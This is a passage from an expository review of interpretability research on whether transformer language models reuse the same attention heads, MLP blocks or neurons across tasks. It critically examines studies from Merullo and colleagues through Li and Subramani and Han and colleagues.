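*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) is the best-known evidence that one circuit can serve more than one task. This and other early comparisons used GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and a small network trained from scratch. They show that two tasks can share a mechanism and how researchers test for it, but they are weak evidence about current models.

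### Names and colours in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo and colleagues compared indirect object identification with Colored Objects, a task they simplified from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. A prompt describes three objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. A solved example comes first, so that the model answers with a colour. No object or colour occurs twice in a description.

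GPT-2 Small was poor at this, so the researchers used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. On the indirect object task, it always preferred the right name to the wrong one. On Colored Objects, it always answered with one of the three colours in the question but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

They then ran path patching on both tasks, working backwards from the output in three rounds, much as Wang and colleagues had. In each round they kept the top 2% of heads, about eight. They patched only attention heads and let the MLP blocks recompute.

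The indirect-object circuit also appeared in the larger model, although Wang and colleagues had seen heads there that did not seem to fit. The main difference from GPT-2 small was in the Negative Mover Head, 19.1, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. It attends to the second "John" instead of "Mary", so it helps the model answer "Mary". It had the largest effect of any head.

| Step | Indirect objects | Colored Objects |
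|---|---|---|
| Find the repeated word | Duplicate Token and Induction Heads link the second "John" to the first | Mostly the same heads link the "pencil" in the question to the "pencil" in the description |
| Tell the Mover Heads where to look | Inhibition Heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 steer them away from "John" | Content Gatherer Heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 steer them towards the pencil's colour |
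| Copy the answer | Mover Heads, including 15.14 and 16.15, copy "Mary" | Mostly the same heads copy "blue" |
| Push down a wrong answer | Head 19.1 lowers "John" | Head 19.1 does almost nothing |

The circuits differ mainly in how they use the repeated word. In the name task the repeated name is the wrong answer, so finding it helps the model attend elsewhere. In the colour task the repeated object is next to the right answer. To check the role of the Content Gatherer Heads, Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about chance for three colours. Blocking three random heads from the same layers in the same way left accuracy at 49.9%.

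Of the 32 heads that appear in either circuit, 25 appear in both, a Jaccard overlap of 78%, which is the figure other papers usually quote. The remaining seven are the three Inhibition Heads and 19.1, found only for names, and three Content Gatherer Heads, found only for colours. The 78% ignores MLP blocks and connections, and it depends on the 2% cutoff. Merullo and colleagues say they do not have an exact way to measure overlap. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) avoids a cutoff. For each task, it maps the accuracy lost when each head in turn is replaced with its average, and it compares two tasks by taking the mean difference between their maps. This still measures only how much each head matters, and two heads can matter equally for different reasons.

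To judge whether a 78% overlap is high, Merullo and colleagues analysed two more tasks in the same model. The Greater-Than circuit had 18 components, of which four were also in the colour circuit and three in the name circuit. The circuit for prompts such as "The capital of France is" had 16 components, of which four were in both the colour and name circuits. All four were Mover Heads, which here copy the capital's name from information gathered at the word "France". These overlaps (17% to 25%) are shares of the new task's own circuit, so Jaccard overlaps would be lower.

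However, Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task, which they already knew from earlier work, because its solution looked like the one Wang and colleagues had described. The overlap therefore can't be used to estimate how often two tasks share a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports that other discovery methods also find large overlaps between tasks that have nothing obvious in common.

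Both prompts contain a repeated noun and a few candidate answers, and in both the answer is a single word that the model can copy from the prompt, although one is a short story about two people and the other is a question with a worked example. The shared Mover Heads are therefore less surprising. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises the same problem about its own experiments. Both of its tasks end in "yes" or "no", so a shared effect could come from how the model weighs evidence or from how it produces yes-or-no answers.

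### Repairing one circuit with the other

The Inhibition Heads are active on Colored Objects, but they attend to all three colours and to the answer of the worked example, which gives the Mover Heads no useful signal. Patching out the Inhibition Heads improved the logit difference by 1–3%. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if the Inhibition Heads could control the Mover Heads in any kind of prompt, making them attend to the wrong colours should fix the model's errors.

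They overwrote the attention of the three Inhibition Heads and head 19.1 at the last word of the prompt. If the question was about the blue pencil, they split each head's attention equally between "black" and "yellow". They did not edit the model's weights or the attention of any other head.

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative Mover Head only | 78.1% |
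| Three Inhibition Heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

After the repair, the model made no mistakes on prompts it had previously got right. The Mover Heads changed as expected from the name circuit, although nobody had adjusted them. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right colour stayed the same or rose, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The heads that had mattered most for the output before the repair tended to gain the most from it (rank correlation 0.69).

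The repair is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap, since shared heads can do different things in each task. It tested whether the heads' roles in one task predict the effects of a change in the other, including effects on later heads. The prediction could have failed: if the Inhibition Heads could only suppress people's names, for example, pointing them at colours should not have helped.

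The 93.7% needs some care, however. The researchers knew which colours were wrong and gave the heads that information, so the figure measures what the wiring can do when it gets the right signal. The result for head 19.1 alone is also easy to explain without any shared circuit, because a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to will help if someone points it at the wrong answers. The 81.5% is more informative, since the Inhibition Heads work mainly through the Mover Heads. (Head 12.3 also affects the output directly, but too little to explain the gain.)

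The repaired step is also the one the two circuits don't share. The experiment shows that the connection from Inhibition Heads to Mover Heads works on both kinds of prompt, but not that GPT-2 Medium uses it to answer colour questions without the intervention. The path patching suggests that the model mostly does not. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question refers to arrives too late, after the layers that contain the Inhibition Heads.

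They also set the attention by hand rather than moving an internal state from a name prompt into a colour prompt. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that this difference matters, because showing that restoring a head repairs the behaviour does not show that its state carries over to another prompt. The heads it examined were causally important and often contained readable information about the task, but moving their states between prompts had no effect, pushed the answer the wrong way, or did no better than a control.

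Some evidence suggests that the signal passed between heads is general. *Talking Heads* (2024) identifies two directions that a duplicate token head seems to use to send information to an inhibition head. On long strings of random tokens, with no names or sentences, these directions separated repeated tokens from unrepeated ones quite well. The paper also uses a third task, in which one sentence lists things to buy, the next gives the order in which to buy them, and the model has to name the item that is left.

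The tasks had fewer heads in common in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output for each task, and found that the tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Some of the name-task heads in XL still acted as Mover Heads on colour prompts, so different heads may perform the same function in each task.

### Numerals, number words and months

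Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) chose much more similar tasks in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*. GPT-2 small had to continue a sequence of numerals, number words or months, all between one and twelve, scattered through short sentences about people's births or lost objects. The researchers removed heads and MLP blocks one at a time, as long as the rest kept at least 80% of the logit difference between the next item and the last one given.

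The numeral circuit contains 14 heads, the number-word circuit 19 and the month circuit 13, with eight heads in all three. Counting from the published lists, the Jaccard overlap is 0.65 for numerals and number words, 0.42 for numerals and months, and 0.45 for number words and months. Lan and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. The scores are percentages of the full model's logit difference:

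| Circuit | On numerals | On number words | On months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Indirect objects | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The indirect-object circuit in the bottom row is a useful control. It had 26 heads and every MLP block but still failed on all three sequences, so the other scores don't simply reflect how much of the model was left running. Both number circuits continue months better than the full model does, while the month circuit recovers less than half of the model's performance on numbers. For numerals, circuit size probably doesn't explain this difference, since the numeral circuit has only one more head than the month circuit. Lan and colleagues suggest that months need fewer components, which would be consistent with the results if the numeral circuit happened to include them all.

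Removing any one of four shared heads (0.1, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1) from a task's circuit lowers performance by at least 20% on every task. Head 4.4 links neighbouring items, but only if they are in order. Head 7.11 seems to carry the sequence information to the last word. Head 9.1 attends to the latest item and raises the score of the next one. When Lan and colleagues gave it numerals from 1 to 97, the next numeral was among its five highest-scoring outputs 87% of the time, compared with 91% for number words.

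Head 9.1 doesn't do the same with months. Given "February", it promotes "third" rather than "March", which suggests that it works with a position in an ordering and that a later component, probably MLP block 9, turns the position into a month. When Lan and colleagues converted the model's internal state into vocabulary scores at each layer, the top token changed from the current item to the next at that block in over 97% of prompts for numerals and months and in 91% for number words.

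The fourth head, 0.1, shows how shared wording can lead to shared circuit components. All three tasks used the same sentences with only the numbers or months changed, and each prompt repeated its phrasing several times. Head 0.1 responds to repeated tokens of any kind, and Lan and colleagues think it matters here because of this repetition and has no special role in sequences. In all three tasks, the answer was also a single token that came next in a familiar order. Lan and colleagues also looked at decreasing sequences, the alphabet and greater-than comparisons, found more differences than similarities, and concentrated on the three tasks that matched best.

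In Llama-2-7B, Lan and colleagues found three heads, 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17, that matter for all three sequence tasks, and two of them resemble heads 4.4 and 9.1 in GPT-2 small. The researchers then removed each task's full set of 80 to 90 heads, out of 1,024, and tested the model on arithmetic. It got 98–100% of two-digit additions wrong, compared with 33% after the removal of 100 random heads. For subtraction the figures were 92–96% and 20%. They conclude that counting and arithmetic share circuits. That may be true, but replacing so many important heads with zeros could damage many abilities, and random heads are a weak control. Removing the circuit of an unrelated task would have been a fairer one.

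### Combining circuits for string edits

In natural language it is hard to say in advance how closely two tasks are related. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, avoided this problem by using ten artificial operations on strings of symbols. For example, "copy" returns the string unchanged, "echo" repeats its last symbol, "repeat" writes the whole string twice, and "reverse" writes it backwards. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters only on these operations and their combinations.

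The circuits consist of individual activations, which are far smaller units than heads. For each operation, an optimiser learned which activations to keep, balancing similarity to the full model's output against circuit size. It replaced the rest with their averages for that operation. Each circuit for a single-string operation closely matched the full model's output on its own task, scoring above 0.94 out of 1.

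Several larger circuits could also do simpler tasks. The "repeat" circuit got 90% of "copy" prompts right, but the "copy" circuit could not do "repeat". Most of the small "copy" circuit lies inside the others, as one would expect if they used copying as a step. The score also depends on which symbols are counted. The "copy" circuit scored 0.64 on "swap", which exchanges the first and last symbols and leaves the rest in place. It scored 0.01 on the symbols that differ between the "copy" and "swap" answers.

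Overlap between circuits was again a poor predictor of function. Most pairs had an overlap of 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for "reverse", "swap" and "shift" overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, but did worse on each other's tasks than many less similar circuits did.

Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that was in either one. Neither the "repeat" circuit nor the "reverse" circuit could do "echo", but the merged circuit got 78% of it right. The merged "swap" and "reverse" circuit reached 33% on "shift", which moves the first symbol to the end. Merging also lowered accuracy on some of the original tasks. Accuracy on "reverse" fell from 96% with the "reverse" circuit alone to 45% after it was merged with "swap". Accuracy on "repeat" fell from 86% to zero when "repeat" was merged with "swap", although the merged circuit contained every part of the "repeat"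 circuit.

Those losses make it hard to see the circuits as independent modules, because adding one module should not destroy another. Repeating and reversing a string also does not produce "echo". The full model could already do "echo" almost perfectly, so the merged circuit probably restored enough of the network to recover that ability. The order of merging also matters, because the averages that replace the removed parts of the network come from the first circuit's task. When zeros were used instead, the patterns among the single-string operations disappeared. Mondorf and colleagues caution that the findings may not extend beyond a small model trained on one dataset whose ten tasks all have the same format.

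### Shared heads behind a shared error

In a more recent study, *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) test for sharing in Llama-3.1-8B. They examine a mistake in which models reuse an answer from earlier in the prompt. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the model gives "Tokyo" a higher score than it would without the first sentence. Niu and colleagues (2025) had argued that the attention heads responsible are mostly specific to the relation, such as that between a country and its capital.

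Zheng and Shi built such prompts for 19 relations in four families, including part–whole relations and categories. For each relation, they searched for the 80 heads whose removal best undid the damage, then removed the same heads when testing the other relations. They scored each removal by the share of the damage it repaired. For example, if the Tokyo sentence cuts the lead of "Beijing" over "Tokyo" by 4 and removing the heads restores 3, the score is 0.75.

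Heads found on a mixture of all the relations scored 1.46 on average, slightly better than the 1.40 for heads found on the relation being tested. Many of the single-relation searches also found the same heads. The 80 heads found most often scored 1.35, while those rarely found scored 0.08. The heads were still somewhat specialised. Relative to the average score on each relation, heads found on the same relation scored 0.51 higher, heads from the same family scored 0.07 higher, and heads from other families scored 0.05 lower.

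Scores above 1 mean that removing the heads did more than undo the damage, so these heads may favour earlier tokens in general. The prompts would support this interpretation, because each states a fact about one subject and then repeats the same wording with another. The heads produce an error shared by the relations, but the model could still find the right answer differently for each one.

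## Why shared components need not mean a shared mechanism

A component can appear in the circuits of two tasks because both tasks use the same procedure, or because the model needs that component for almost everything it does. The overlap score can be the same in either case. Li and Subramani argue that earlier comparisons, including the one that found a 78% overlap between the name and colour circuits, took shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm without ruling out the second possibility. That is a little harsh on Merullo and colleagues, who also compared their circuits with those of two unrelated tasks and found much less overlap. Li and Subramani went further and tested two properties they think any circuit should have. A circuit is consistent if most of the same parts recur across examples of one task. It is specific if removing it harms its own task more than it harms other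 tasks.

### Removing the wrong circuit

Li and Subramani used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic ("true and (false or true) ="), indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in the prompt, and the Easy and Challenge halves of ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science exam questions. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B.

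They scored every part of the model on each of 1,000 examples per task. A part entered the task's circuit if it scored in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and once with individual MLP neurons. These models have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks combined, and each has more than 229,000 MLP neurons.

The parts were also scored with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG is attribution patching with the slope averaged over several points. RelP, short for relevance patching, uses the same change in activation but takes the slope from a modified backward pass that treats attention weights and normalisation as constants.

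To test specificity, they set all of a circuit's activations to zero and measured the accuracy lost on 200 new prompts. Let Δ(A, B) be the accuracy that task A loses when the researchers remove task B's circuit. Then

specificity gap of A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the five other tasks

If removing the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 90 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 60 on average, the gap is 30 points. If the drop is 90 points in both cases, the gap is zero, and the "addition circuit" is no more specific to addition than the other five.

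| Parts and scoring method | Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | Accuracy lost beyond a random removal, as a share of the original | Specificity gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 |

The component circuits are consistent but not specific. The neuron circuits are specific, but almost all the neurons in any one example's circuit appear in fewer than half of the other examples. The pattern held when Li and Subramani removed parts by replacing their activations with averages instead of zeros. The gaps were then 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons.

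The RelP component circuits are weaker than their 5.4 suggests. Removing them hurts performance only a little more than removing random components does. The gap comes from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points each. In the other three models it is between −1.0 and 1.1.

Changing the scoring method also changes the circuit more than changing the task does. For the same task in the same model, the EAP-IG and RelP component circuits have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlap by 0.56.

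### How much overlap to expect

Whether 0.56 is a lot depends on what chance would give. Suppose a model has N components and each of two circuits holds a random fraction k of them. On average they have k²N components in common and together cover 2kN − k²N, so

J ≈ k / (2 − k)

With k = 0.1 this is 0.1 / 1.9, or 0.053. The observed overlap is more than ten times as high.

That comparison makes the overlap look more meaningful than it is, because the circuits don't draw evenly on attention heads and MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which only 26 are MLP blocks. A 10% circuit contains about 23 components, so if the scoring method chose only MLP blocks, each circuit would leave out just three of them. Any two circuits would then share at least 20 of the 26 blocks, an overlap of at least 0.77, however different their tasks were.

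This calculation is idealised, since the real circuits contain some heads and vary in size, but it comes close to the observed overlap. MLP blocks make up 93.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in one Gemma model and 98.5% in the other. In the published counts for Gemma 2 2B, two circuits typically share about 20 components and have two to four each of their own, which again gives an overlap of roughly 0.77. The circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects are identical in at least one of the two models, yet it is implausible that Gemma evaluates "true and false" by the same method it uses to identify who received an object.

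The same shortage of blocks undermines part of the necessity test. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with the same number and type of components chosen at random from outside it. When a circuit contains 23 or 24 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks, only two or three remain outside it, so no properly matched control exists. For these circuits, the test therefore compares a model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks with one that has lost mostly heads.

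The scoring method's general bias towards blocks explains less of the overlap between circuits in Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 blocks and 672 heads. The average circuit there has about 20 blocks and 38 heads. If that many blocks and heads were chosen at random for each circuit, two circuits would overlap by about 0.17. The overlap calculated from the published counts is about 0.35, so the method also favours the same particular blocks and heads from task to task.

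Seventeen components, 14 MLP blocks and three heads, appear in all six of that model's circuits. Under the same assumption of random choice, about three blocks and practically no heads would appear in all six. Li and Subramani found that head 4.10 puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the beginning of the text, whatever the task. Head 15.18 attends mostly to the body of the prompt and picks out the tokens that matter for the task, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on "true" and "false" in Boolean logic, and 47% on the names in the indirect object task. Head 9.21 falls between these two and attends to the answer labels in the multiple-choice tasks. None of these roles is specific to one task. Li and Subramani did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks, which make up most of the shared components.

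Components that belong to only one of two tasks' circuits may still be specific to that task. To test this, Li and Subramani took the components that appeared in every example's circuit, divided them for each pair of tasks into a shared part and two exclusive parts, and removed each part separately. Removing an exclusive part mostly harmed other tasks as much as its own. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. The number of MLP blocks in each circuit may explain this. In both Llama models, the circuit for every addition example contains all 28 MLP blocks, while circuits for the ARC questions average 17 to 21. The components exclusive to addition would then include the blocks that the other tasks rely on least.

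### Smaller parts

Neuron circuits seem like the obvious remedy, and the removal test supports them, although it does not show a clean separation between tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the addition neurons completely destroys the model's ability to add. For the colour question and the two ARC tasks, removing a task's own circuit reduces its accuracy by 55–72% of the original. Removing another task's neurons still reduces accuracy on these four tasks by 26–31%.

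The low overlap between neuron circuits is less informative. Apart from the two ARC tasks, no pair in any model overlaps by more than 0.19, and most are close to zero. But the Jaccard score cannot exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger, and these circuits differ greatly in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for ARC Challenge contains 173 neurons and the one for the colour question 6,874, so their overlap would be only 0.025 even if the first lay entirely inside the second. On average, the ARC Challenge circuit shares 63 neurons with another task's circuit, whereas about two would be shared by chance. ARC Easy must account for much of that average, but the neuron circuits still have more in common than the near-zero scores suggest.

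Two neuron circuits failed the removal test altogether. Li and Subramani found that removing the circuit for indirect objects left accuracy unchanged. Boolean logic is hard to judge because most of the models do little better than guessing at it, so they have little accuracy to lose.

A finer unit might have kept the specificity and recovered the consistency. Li and Subramani tried sparse features in Gemma 2 2B, using a public set of autoencoders with 425,984 features in total. Here are the averages over the six tasks, with the gap as a share of original accuracy:

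| Parts | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 91–100% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Sparse features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Features behave much like neurons. Most of the gain in consistency comes from addition, where it rose from 4% to 41%. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons, so a researcher at least has less to interpret.

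The indirect object task shows why a fine-grained circuit can vary between examples even when the procedure is the same. Removing the 256 features that recurred across its examples left accuracy at 100%, while removing each example's own top features made the right name vastly less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name change from prompt to prompt. A model that looks up "Mary" and "Alice" in the same way may well use different features for the two names. How consistently a model reuses features or components therefore does not prove whether it solves the examples in the same way.

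### Keeping a circuit and removing it

These results seem to contradict Rai and colleagues' finding that Llama's addition circuit was worse than useless for entity binding. If the circuits of unrelated tasks are nearly interchangeable, an addition circuit should work at least partly for entity binding.

Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit is sufficient by keeping it and cutting everything else, while Li and Subramani tested whether a circuit is necessary by removing only that circuit. Suppose addition needs blocks M1 and M2 and head A, and entity binding needs M1, M2 and head B. The two circuits then share two of four components, an overlap of 0.5. Entity binding fails when only the addition circuit is kept, because head B is missing, and also when only the addition circuit is removed, because M1 and M2 are missing.

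Small differences can have a large effect in sufficiency tests, since a single missing link can ruin a circuit that has everything else. In necessity tests, removing a shared part can hurt every task that uses it, even if the part only prepares the input. These tests can also miss parts that matter, because a backup may take over, as it did when Wang and colleagues removed the Name Mover Heads.

The experiments also define components differently. Rai and colleagues selected edges, and Li and Subramani selected nodes. Two tasks can share a node without sharing any edges, and removing the node cuts every route through it, including those that only the other task uses.

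A third difference is what replaces the missing activations. Rai and colleagues used values from corrupted prompts that closely resemble the originals, which left intact whatever the model does the same way on both. Replacing activations with zeros removes that shared processing too. Using averages is less disruptive, but it erases whatever a block computes for the particular word it is processing, so a block that prepares every word for later layers would still stop working.

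### Formal and functional language tasks

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested the same circuits for both overlap and sufficiency, and the two tests gave different results. Their question came from evidence in neuroscience that a network of regions in the human brain seems to respond to language but not to mathematics, code or reasoning about other people. Mahowald and colleagues suggested in 2024 that language models might reason better with a similar division, either built in or emerging in training.

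Five of the ten tasks test formal competence, the ability to get the form of language right. These include making a verb agree with its subject, completing "Roses are a type of" with "flower", and forming the plural of an invented word such as "trult". The other five test functional competence: indirect objects, entity tracking, Colored Objects, Greater-Than and naming a country's capital. In each of five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85.

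| Pair of tasks | Median edge overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the direction |

Measured by circuit overlap, these models have no language network. Circuits for formal tasks overlap with one another hardly more than they do with circuits for functional tasks, and when the researchers grouped tasks by their overlap scores, the groups did not match the formal–functional division. The highest overlaps were between closely related tasks, with a score of 0.43 between the country-to-capital and capital-to-country tasks and an average of 0.27 among the indirect object, Colored Objects and entity tracking tasks.

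Cross-task faithfulness scores show a faint division between formal and functional tasks. Circuits of both types do better on other tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type, and grouping the tasks by these scores put all the formal tasks together. The separation was clearer when Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole nodes and with individual neurons.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle trust cross-task faithfulness more than overlap, because overlap gives every edge the same weight, however much of the effect it carries. This is a good argument, but the faithfulness scores are low. A median of 0.11 means that a typical formal circuit recovers about a tenth of the model's behaviour on another formal task, which is poor evidence that the two tasks use the same mechanism. The journal version of their paper (2026) concludes that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms,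 "even if not all mechanisms are strictly necessary for all formal tasks". The experiments in the 2025 version compare what circuits can do alone, so they are weak support for a claim about necessity.

These circuits also show the difference between sharing nodes and sharing edges. Every circuit includes every MLP block in the model, but the median edge overlap is only 0.11. Nearly all the shared edges connect one MLP block to another. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone". They had expected a shared input stage, like the brain's visual system, which processes written words before the language regions do. Such a stage should sit in the early layers, but the backbone spans the whole depth of the network.

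Deleting the backbone from every circuit shrank the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. The backbone contained only edges common to all the circuits, so an edge used by all but one of the tasks would have stayed in those circuits and kept the overlap up.

Hanna and colleagues also checked whether the remaining similarity arises because they had posed every functional task in words. They added arithmetic in symbols ("25 + 3 =") and a task of repeating the last of four random tokens. The average overlap with the formal tasks was 0.09, about the same as before, so the shared components are not simply the ones that process English.

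### A shared trunk for judging

Tasks can also share the first part of a procedure but differ in the last. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) claims to have found such a case. Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and the grades change with the format requested. Gemma-3-12B, for instance, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

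Feldhus and colleagues studied five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on five judging tasks, including grammatical acceptability, sentence similarity and the star rating of a review. For each dataset they traced one circuit for a rating from 1 to 5 and another for a category such as yes or no. They call the intersection the Latent Evaluator and the parts outside it Task Formatters. In Gemma-3-12B, the rating circuits of any two tasks shared about half or more of their components. On one dataset, three of 17 heads served both formats, nine served only ratings and five only categories.

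Any two circuits have an intersection, as the Gemma 2 results make plain, so the researchers had to show that this one does something specific. They set it to zero and tested the models on general knowledge, with a random set of the same number of heads and blocks as a control. Judging collapsed. These are the accuracies on two groups of knowledge questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style test where guessing scores 25%:

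| Model | Parts removed | Clinical questions: before, after (random control) | Physics: before, after (random control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 blocks | 78, 48 (20) | 53, 38 (23) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 blocks | 76, 47 (22) | 41, 24 (21) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 blocks | 79, 18 (56) | 52, 22 (28) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 blocks | 88, 85 (63) | 69, 64 (56) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 blocks | 79, 82 (80) | 62, 59 (57) |

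Feldhus and colleagues call every model except Gemma-3-12B modular because removing the evaluator damaged knowledge less than removing random parts did. This is a low bar, since Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each still lost about 30 points on the clinical questions. In Gemma-3-27B neither removal had much effect, so the comparison can't show whether the evaluator is specific to its task or just unimportant. The random controls matched the number and type of parts but not their depth, and a random draw can include an early block that all later layers depend on. Removing the evaluator may have done less damage partly because it sits in the middle and later layers.

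The design is still better than counting shared components. Feldhus and colleagues changed the tasks' format but kept their content, and some of their knowledge tests use the same yes/no and true/false answers as the judging tasks. On CREAK, a set of statements to verify, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.5% intact, 84% without its evaluator, and 48% after the random removal. Evidently the evaluator was not just the components that write short answers. But Llama without its evaluator fell to 47.5% on the same statements, no better than after the random removal, so this conclusion doesn't hold for every model they call modular.

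### When two tasks have the same answers

Without such controls, tasks that share an answer format can appear to share reasoning. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* warns of this problem in its own yes/no tasks. The study gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, a sequence of 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and measured how the model's preference between two answer words shifted as the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. It then searched for a few attention heads that carried the shift at the last position of the prompt.

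They also wrote a language task in which sixteen short reports each support one of two states, such as an item being open or closed, and the model must determine whether one state has more support than the other. Removing eight heads chosen only on symbol prompts with yes/no answers lowered accuracy on this task by 8.2 points. Removing eight heads chosen on the language task itself lowered it by 15.2 points, and removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8. So about half of the effect carries over from symbols to sentences.

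Changing the answer words gives some idea of how much such heads depend on the answer format. The researchers chose heads using "various" and "successful" as the two answers, then kept those heads fixed while swapping in other answer pairs and leaving the symbols and counts unchanged. With "yes" and "no", removing the fixed heads still eliminated 77% of the shift, against 81% for heads chosen afresh. With "cat" and "dog", it eliminated only 38%, against 64%, and the two sets of heads had an overlap of 0.24. In a wider scan of 1,024 combinations of conditions, the fixed heads met the researchers' thresholds for strong reuse in 6%. So what such heads do depends at least partly on the words the model has to produce. This isn't very surprising, since the heads were picked at the position where the model gives its answer, and it doesn't rule out shared processing earlier in the prompt.

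The same worry applies to three of Li and Subramani's six tasks, which are multiple-choice questions. Their corrupted prompts keep the question but reorder the answers, so the right letter changes while the right answer stays the same. The scores will mostly reflect how the model gets from an answer to its letter, and less how it knows the science. Under RelP, the component circuits of the colour question and the ARC tasks overlap by 0.46 to 0.86, among the highest figures for that method.

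### Separate neurons for separate kinds of reasoning

Larger models give the strongest evidence that related tasks share components that unrelated tasks don't. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They sorted the tasks into language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, because each engages a different network in the human brain. For each task, they scored the MLP neurons by attribution patching and kept the top 0.1%.

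Two tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, and two from different domains 3.0%. A grouping algorithm that saw only the overlaps nearly reproduced the four domains. Han and colleagues then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with those from an alternative version of the problem and tested the model on every other task:

| Domain whose neurons they replaced | Accuracy lost on other tasks in that domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
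|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

On average the loss was 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 across domains. Zeros and averages gave similar results.

Tasks in one domain share vocabulary, so the neurons might only be responding to whether a prompt is about people or materials. GPT-2 helps rule this out because it can represent such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks, and its neurons separated language from everything else without separating the three kinds of reasoning. But GPT-2 also differs from the other models in many ways besides its ability to reason. Han and colleagues ran further checks and report that the overlaps carry information beyond prompt similarity.

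This need not contradict Hanna and colleagues, who found no special overlap among formal language tasks even at the level of neurons, because the two groups measured different things. Hanna and colleagues counted each entry in the output vectors of heads and blocks as a neuron, and their circuits had to be large enough to reproduce most of the behaviour. Han and colleagues looked at units inside the MLP blocks and kept one in a thousand. A short list of the most important neurons can show structure that is diluted in a longer one. Han and colleagues also studied far larger models, and it is unclear which of these differences matters.

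Han and colleagues' results conflict less with Li and Subramani's. Both studies find that removing neurons does specific damage, and Han and colleagues extend this finding to models up to 30 times larger. They don't test whether whole blocks are specific. They also average scores over a task before choosing neurons, so their results don't show how many of the chosen neurons matter on any single example. In the smaller models, very few did.

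An overlap of 12.9% also leaves room for large differences within a domain, since two lists of equal length with that overlap have about 23% of their neurons in common. The formal domain includes the same sums in digits and in words, which one would expect to share neurons, and such pairs raise the average. The parallel with the brain is also looser than the paper's title implies. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of these tasks have never been tested directly in people, so the assignment of tasks to brain networks is partly a hypothesis.

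### Reuse as an advantage

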